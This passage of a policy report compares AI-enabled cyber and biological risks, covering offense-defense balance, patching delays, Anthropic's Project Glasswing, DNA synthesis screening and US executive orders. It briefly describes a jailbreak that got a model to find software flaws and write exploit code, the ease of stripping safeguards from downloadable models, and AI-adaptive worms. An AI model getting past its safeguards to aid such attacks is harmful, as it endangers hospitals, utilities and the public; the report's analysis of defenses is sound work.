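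Van der Merwe found no single technical problem that would prevent such an attack. The main obstacle seems to be the scale of the operation. That offers limited protection, because AI agents have already let small groups run many intrusions at once. But the US grid has more than 7,300 power plants and 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, and breaking into one company doesn't give an attacker control of the rest.

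Recent attacks on infrastructure have been much smaller. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a Washington Free Beacon editorial from summer 2026, says that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days while water plants in 12 US states also came under attack. It calls the British case the most successful known attack of its kind, but adds that the plant was fairly minor and the damage small. McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* reported in March 2026 that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

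A worm could cause widespread damage without the attacker breaking into each target individually. Amodei's argument for biology begins with the fact that a pathogen spreads by itself, but WannaCry and NotPetya did too. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modeled how AI might help attackers build similar worms that destroy data, partly because few researchers had published models of how AI's hacking skills would lead to harm. Scientific American describes a prototype worm that uses AI to adapt as it spreads, whereas older worms could only follow their designers' instructions. The researchers who tested it used only an isolated virtual network, but they warned that hospitals, water systems and power supplies were at risk.

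Even so, the published scenarios are much less costly than a pandemic. A $100 billion grid attack would cost 1% as much as the pandemic in the first example. If it also killed 10,000 people, the total would double to $200 billion, or 2%. A cyber attack could come closer if it left whole regions without power for months, because cities need electricity for water, food and medical care. But the attackers would have to keep breaking the grid faster than engineers could repair it.

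## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Amodei and Anthropic both gave cyber less weight than biology, partly because AI might also help cyber defenders. They saw less reason to expect a similar benefit in biology. If AI helps people fix software as much as it helps others break into it, better models need not lead to more damage. So far AI has made flaws much easier to find, but fixing them still depends on people, and some organizations have far too few people to do it.

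### How the balance can shift

Scholars of war have applied the idea of an offense-defense balance to weapons as different as machine guns and malware, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the idea can describe the temptation to attack, the damage done and the effort each side needs, and that a single verdict on which side is ahead is not very useful. AI might, for example, lead to more thefts of data but shorter shutdowns of important systems.

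In 2019, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more in cybersecurity, attackers tend to benefit while total investment is low, and defenders once it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that this result matters in practice only if companies spend the money on defense.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes a share *r* of the flaws it finds. The number left for the attacker to use is then:

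*usable flaws* = 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 74 |

When attackers and defenders both search poorly, they seldom find the same flaw, so better tools at first give the attacker more flaws to use. Once both search very well, a defender that fixes most of its discoveries has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. In this model, better searching eventually favors the defender only if it fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. A defender that fixes only a fifth falls further behind with every improvement. The exact threshold means little, because real flaws vary in difficulty and an attacker may need only one.

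In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expected AI to make networks safer as long as defenders kept pace with the discovery of flaws. He pointed out that defenders design the systems and can slow an attacker, for instance by requiring a person's approval before a program deletes important files. They can also run large AI models on their own servers, while an intruder may have to keep data transfers small to avoid setting off alerts.

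Lohn also saw a disadvantage for defenders, who need reliability more than originality. A bad patch can cause the damage it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker whose code fails can usually try again. He thought AI developers got more credit for giving models new abilities than for making them do simple tasks without mistakes, which suits attackers better.

In May 2025, Lohn called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, he warned that AI-assisted attackers could break such defenses down, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Caleb Withers had reached a similar view in CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025). He found that AI had historically helped defenders, but feared that the growing cost of running the best models would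 favor attackers, who can spend their money on a single target while defenders have to pay to protect every system.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it is real, judge how serious it is and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write, test and release a patch, and every user has to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner.

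AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches most, because a computer can test both repeatedly. It is less reliable at judging severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes 27 published flaws whose Mythos Preview ratings could be compared with those of maintainers and independent scorers. Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case, an attacker would first have needed a privileged internal password. Such conditions are hard to see in the source code, and a team that trusted the model's ratings would have started with the wrong repairs.

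AI helps defenders least with installing patches. In DARPA's contest, AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch, but an official at ARPA-H, the contest's co-sponsor, has said that patching a flaw in health care takes 491 days. The 45 minutes cover work on source code, while the 491 days include installing the patch on machines that hospitals are using. If writing the patch took two weeks of those 491 days, cutting that to 45 minutes would still leave about 477 days.

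Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to install patches. In the DARPA podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Jennifer Roberts, an office director at ARPA-H, says that they have many types of device that need to work around the clock, and that a third of American hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy. Lohn recommended funding ways to install patches without shutting a system down, which would help keep devices running but would not fix hospitals' finances.

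A patch can put users who are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can work out from it what was wrong, as those behind the automated attacks on French websites did. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used AI to turn a known flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. At that speed, an attacker could have an exploit more than a year before the average hospital installs the patch.

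### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations, but not the public, access to Mythos Preview. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among those organizations. In June, Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more organizations that could meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

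Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities by July. Anthropic thinks that total is too low because it comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners fixed.

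The record of repairs is clearer for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself:

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 217 |

Most of the findings had not reached maintainers, so the numbers don't mean that maintainers ignored more than 99% of the flaws. By May, outside security firms had checked only 1,900 findings and confirmed 1,726 as real. Anthropic also said that the 90-day period was still running and that it had probably missed some repairs. But it acknowledged that the people who check and fix flaws were overloaded, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

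By November, the 90 days had long passed for any flaw reported in May. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, called the 217 fixes "a staggering failure." In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, so Anthropic's own tally of repairs may well be too low. He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and questioned whether the danger was as great as Anthropic had claimed. This is somewhat reassuring about the published flaws, but the count excludes any that Anthropic has not yet made public.

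Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months. He had warned in September that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix them first. The delay also gives attackers time to find them.

Companies repairing their own software did much better. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model less skilled at hacking than Mythos. Outsiders' work with Mythos had led to fewer recorded repairs. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the companies being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually had to go through volunteers.

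In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner whose results the maintainers check themselves. The maintainers of Curl, the data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the scanner's first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck. The scanner removes a bottleneck at Anthropic by giving more work to maintainers who had said they were overloaded.

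### Defenses against a biological attack

AI also helps defenders in biology, which offsets some of the help it gives attackers. But most analysts think attackers start with the advantage. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded in August 2025 that biology favored the attacker, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that AI may increase that advantage.

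*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (November 2023) argues that even a very capable AI model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A better model therefore helps a biological defender less than it helps a programmer, who can usually repair a flaw after finding it.

Of the defenses against biological misuse, synthesis screening is the most like software defense. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and if it finds a match, its staff check the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. A fixed list can miss a new sequence, so CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls such lists insufficient for a world where new organisms are relatively easy to design. According to a summary in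 EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, researchers found in 2025 that AI-designed sequences could pass screening software, and a repair raised detection to about 97% but left gaps.

The repair worked much like a software patch, since sellers could update their screening without having to protect each possible victim. But screening only stops attackers who buy from a company that uses it. Once a disease is spreading, defenders have to detect it and protect a great many people.

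AI could help detect a biological attack by picking out unusual patterns of illness, and could help trace the attack to its source. Experts at a workshop of the Center for Global Security Research, part of a US national laboratory, judged that the technology for a strong biological defense was largely available, but according to CGSR (2026), nobody had yet combined it into one system. An early warning is of little use if no laboratory can confirm it and no official is ready to act.

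AI may also speed up vaccine design, but design was a small part of the delay during COVID-19. Moderna designed its vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. Regulators authorized the first vaccines that December, after human trials, and most of the world waited longer for doses. As with patches in hospitals, AI mainly shortens a step that was already short. Faster trials and spare factory capacity would save more time, and governments have to arrange both before an outbreak.

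Protective equipment benefits least from AI, but AI also does little to help attackers defeat it. A good respirator filters out small particles whatever virus they carry, so an attacker can't easily get past it by redesigning the virus. Somebody still has to make the respirators, store them and get them to people in time.

A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that current AI can help people modify existing viruses but cannot invent one from nothing. The researcher therefore treats the ability to fight known viruses as the basis of defense. If that is right, a government can prepare for many AI-assisted attacks without predicting exactly what an AI model might design.

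*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND (2026) published in August, combines many of these measures. In it, Steph Guerra and her colleagues propose nine safeguards against attacks at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring AI models and sharing warning signs. The other three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks. Deterrence depends on convincing attackers that an outbreak would achieve little or that investigators would identify them.

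Guerra said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that safeguards on AI models might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't by themselves slow a sophisticated state program. Her team had also found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from capable models that anyone can download. She was more hopeful that early detection and attribution could discourage states. But RAND cautions that some of the nine safeguards will take years to build and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

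### Which defenders gain, and when

Over the next few years, cyber defenders with plenty of money and staff will probably gain about as much as attackers. Companies such as Mozilla can search their own code, repair it and send the update to users. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI automation changes conflict least when state-backed hackers attack large, well-funded organizations. Even these defenders can struggle to fix all the flaws they find. Help Net Security reports that in a survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders by the software security company Echo, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they rely on was finding more flaws than they could fix.

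In the short run, poorly resourced defenders gain less than attackers. AISI found that downloadable models took 4 to 7 months to catch up with earlier models. If they catch up with Mythos as quickly, attackers could download something similar well before an average patch is completed in health care, which takes about 16 months. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for volunteer-run and nonprofit software projects to use its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic offre Claude Mythos 5 con Claude Security*. The credits pay for more AI work, but these projects may have a greater need for people to review it.

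The long-run case for cyber defense is better because developers can protect against whole groups of flaws at once. After Anthropic examined OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, OpenSSH's developers made about 20% of the code inaccessible to people who had not logged in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic as saying that such changes reduce the risk from every unknown flaw in that code. Lohn recommended more work on software whose security can be proved mathematically, though only a few small pieces exist so far. Small organizations would benefit too, since they use much of the same software as large ones, but only after they replace or update their old machines.

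Biological defense could also improve over the long run through better detection, stockpiles and faster vaccine production. But governments have to pay for most of this in advance, and little of it follows automatically from better AI. Software companies, by contrast, have their own reasons to use AI to fix their products. Poorer countries would probably wait longest for vaccines again, and a disease that spread there could reach richer countries too. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect defenders' gains to offset attackers' gains less in biology than in cybersecurity.

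The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers is weak where defenders are slow to install fixes, as an official in 2023 could already have seen from WannaCry. When it disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many of the hospitals' computers did not have it.

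## What policy achieved against each risk

Giving a risk more weight helps only if some protection exists when the danger arrives. Most federal measures from 2023 had ended or stalled before AI became clearly dangerous in either cyber offense or biology. AI companies' safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer, and Anthropic later used similar methods to stop people from hacking with its models.

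### The fate of Executive Order 14110

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The reporting rules had taken effect by January 2024, when the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems had to send safety test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed what any company did.

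The general threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations covered almost nothing in that time. Nobody has shown publicly that any model released in 2024 passed it. The first model to pass it was probably Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk announced in early January 2025 that the main training run was complete, and Epoch AI later estimated that training had taken several times 10²⁶ operations. xAI released the model in February, after the order was revoked. Companies also had to report planned training, so the threshold may have produced some reports before any model passed it.

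The biological threshold, a thousand times lower than the general one, covered a prominent model. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. The company also chose to remove some viral data before training the smaller, downloadable version, but the order required only a report. In February 2025, a month after the repeal, the Arc Institute published Evo 2, a DNA model trained with about twice as much computing as ESM3, and no federal rule required its makers to report anything. The lower threshold covered relevant models sooner than the general one did, but it gave officials little power over them.

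The National Academies published the order's study of AI and biology in March 2025, after the order had been revoked. The study concluded that existing AI tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch.

On the cyber side, Homeland Security finished its pilot of AI tools for finding software flaws in July 2024. The department found that the tools worked best as a supplement to existing ones and sometimes helped too little to justify the time analysts spent learning them. That was probably a fair judgment of the tools available, but a year later the systems in DARPA's contest found most of the flaws planted in real programs. A single pilot could not keep officials informed about an ability changing so fast. The Commerce Department proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

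### Screening orders for DNA

The most practical biological measure in the 2023 order was the synthesis screening framework, which the White House science office published in April 2024 and revised that September. From April 2025, researchers with federal money were to buy only from sellers who screened their orders. By October 2026, those sellers were to check sequences as short as 50 letters of genetic code, instead of 200. But in May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version, which left the measure in doubt. Also in May 2025, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, having become less sure that its models were safe.

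In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the letter's signatories. They also wanted sellers to keep records so investigators could trace an order after an attack. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, screening was still voluntary, although Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in February that would require sellers to check the order and the customer.

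AI executives can easily support a law that burdens another industry. The signatures of DNA sellers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies are more persuasive, because these companies would have to obey the law. They would also benefit from it, since it would bind competitors who save money by not screening.

### What the companies had ready

Anthropic planned its biological safeguards before it needed them. In October 2024 it published a plan with four layers, which Anthropic (2026) still includes in its record of changes to its scaling policy. The first layer controlled who could use a model with looser safeguards. The second used classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. The third was slower monitoring of past conversations, and the fourth was a quick response to jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safeguards.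 Seven months later, Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter standard the plan was meant to meet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no equivalent trigger for cyber. The company promised only to keep assessing the risk and to consider phased releases. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, adding published safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and version 3.2 gave the trust that oversees Anthropic more power over outside reviews. None of the company's public notes on these changes mentions a cyber threshold. Version 3.3, which took effect seven weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

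Anthropic therefore seems to have kept Mythos Preview from the public by choice, not because its policy required it. Under version 3.1, which took effect five days before the announcement, Anthropic could take precautions beyond those in the policy. The company was careful despite the missing threshold, and did roughly what it was supposed to consider under version 2.2. But outsiders had no written standard they could use to predict the decision, or to object if Anthropic had released the model publicly.

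OpenAI had included cyber in its framework since December 2023, so when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in February 2026, its policy already required safeguards before release. But having the category did not make OpenAI more restrictive than Anthropic. By June the public could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was somewhat weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI might also have held back a model as strong as Mythos. A threshold commits a company to acting on a dangerous ability, but the company can still decide that safeguards are enough and release the model.

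### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order that prioritized cyber risk more clearly than any 2023 federal document had prioritized biological risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 created the category "covered frontier model" but did not define it. Agencies had until August 1 to develop classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models belonged in it, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on each model, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

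The order calls on developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* describes the arrangement as a continuation of the July 2023 voluntary commitments, now aimed at cybersecurity.

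| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How officials identify a model | Published limits on computing power, pending technical rules | Classified tests of cyber ability |
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary early access |
| Biology | Lower computing threshold, screening, studies | No role in the definition |
| Cyber defense | Pilots, assessments, guidelines | Stronger federal networks, a center for sharing flaws, help for states and infrastructure operators |

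Choosing models by what they can do is better in principle than choosing them by computing power, which is a poor guide to hacking skill. But a developer could work out for itself whether a training run would pass 10²⁶ operations, while under the new order it has to ask the government. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had met the August 1 deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found nothing published by September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. *Five questions the US government should answer*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a rough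 measure of computing power or ability, so that developers at least know whether officials may review their model.

The defensive measures had short deadlines and little new money. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to set up a center, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials could share information about software flaws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on money Congress had already approved, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the center. The order also directs officials to hire more cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment program that had taken on only ten people by late May.

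The order contains nothing comparable on biological weapons. The law firm DLA Piper, in *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026), expects that similar arrangements could follow for them as models improve. If they do, the government will have built its system for cyber offense, the risk that materialized first, and later extended it to biological misuse, which it had warned about more strongly in 2023.

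### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Executive Order 14409 stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and given Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned both off for everyone.

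Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but some of the models belonged to other developers, so outsiders could repeat the tests.

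If the tests were right, the restriction did very little to limit attackers. But it cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 for defense, and the first of them waited two weeks to regain access. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. SecureBio notes that the department can still reimpose the restrictions.

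The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They report that lawyers questioned whether export controls could be used this way. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, describes the result as licensing without a law or public rules in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that restricting the models may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president deciding such cases in secret, an objection that would apply equally to a biological model.

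### Rules that cover both risks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It kept the 2023 order's general computing threshold but not the lower one for biological models. Under the law, a model counts as a potential cause of catastrophe if it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but for a cyberattack it counts only if it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

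That is close to the distinction in the federal texts of 2023. The people behind GTG-1002, a later cyber campaign, approved each break-in and chose which data to steal. A far more destructive campaign run the same way might still fall outside the definition, even if AI did most of the work. New York's legislature made a similar distinction in its first version of the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

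The White House also returned to treating the risks together. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump in which they promised to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

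### What more weight on cyber could have bought

The simplest change to the 2023 order would have been a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on code, to match the one for biology. That threshold would probably have covered the wrong models, because the strongest hacking abilities came from large general-purpose models such as Mythos. It would also have ended with the rest of the order in January 2025.

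OpenAI's framework shows that Anthropic could easily have written a cyber threshold into its policy. The threshold might not have changed the decision about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back anyway. The larger benefit would have come from making the threshold usable. When the Fable dispute began, companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and its partners then began drafting a standard. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure. If such a standard had existed in 2025, officials might have asked for a repair without having the model shut down.

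Officials could also have prepared for staged releases, in which defenders get a model before the public does. They would have needed a list of organizations to include, rules for sharing what those organizations found, and an agreed length for the head start. Anthropic improvised all of this in 2026, and it released Fable to the public only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. More planning could have brought in hospitals and water utilities earlier, although early access does little for an organization that takes more than a year to install a patch.

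Money for patching would probably have done the most good, and the case for it didn't depend on any forecast about AI. In March 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for $800 million to help about 2,000 poorer hospitals with basic cybersecurity, or roughly $400,000 each, and for another $500 million in incentives. Congress did not provide the money. The executive order could not have supplied it, because a president cannot create a budget by order. More emphasis on cyber in 2023 would have helped here only if it had persuaded Congress to fund the request.

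Most of this would have diverted few resources from work on biological misuse. The biological measures of 2023 were mostly cheap. Sellers bore much of the cost of screening, and even the large laboratory trial of 2025 cost $1.9 million, less than five hospitals would have received under the hospital request. Cyber and biological tests also need different specialists.

The engineers who build safeguards are harder to divide between the two risks. In the month before Fable's release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. If it had made a similar move in 2024, while it was still building its biological classifiers, the classifiers might have been ready some months later than May 2025. Such a delay doesn't look very dangerous now, because the laboratory trial that summer found little benefit to beginners, but nobody had those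 results when Anthropic was deciding what to build first. The work on biology also helped with cyber later. Anthropic defended against hacking in Fable 5 with classifiers, monitoring and jailbreak response, the same kinds of defense it had planned in 2024 mainly for CBRN weapons.
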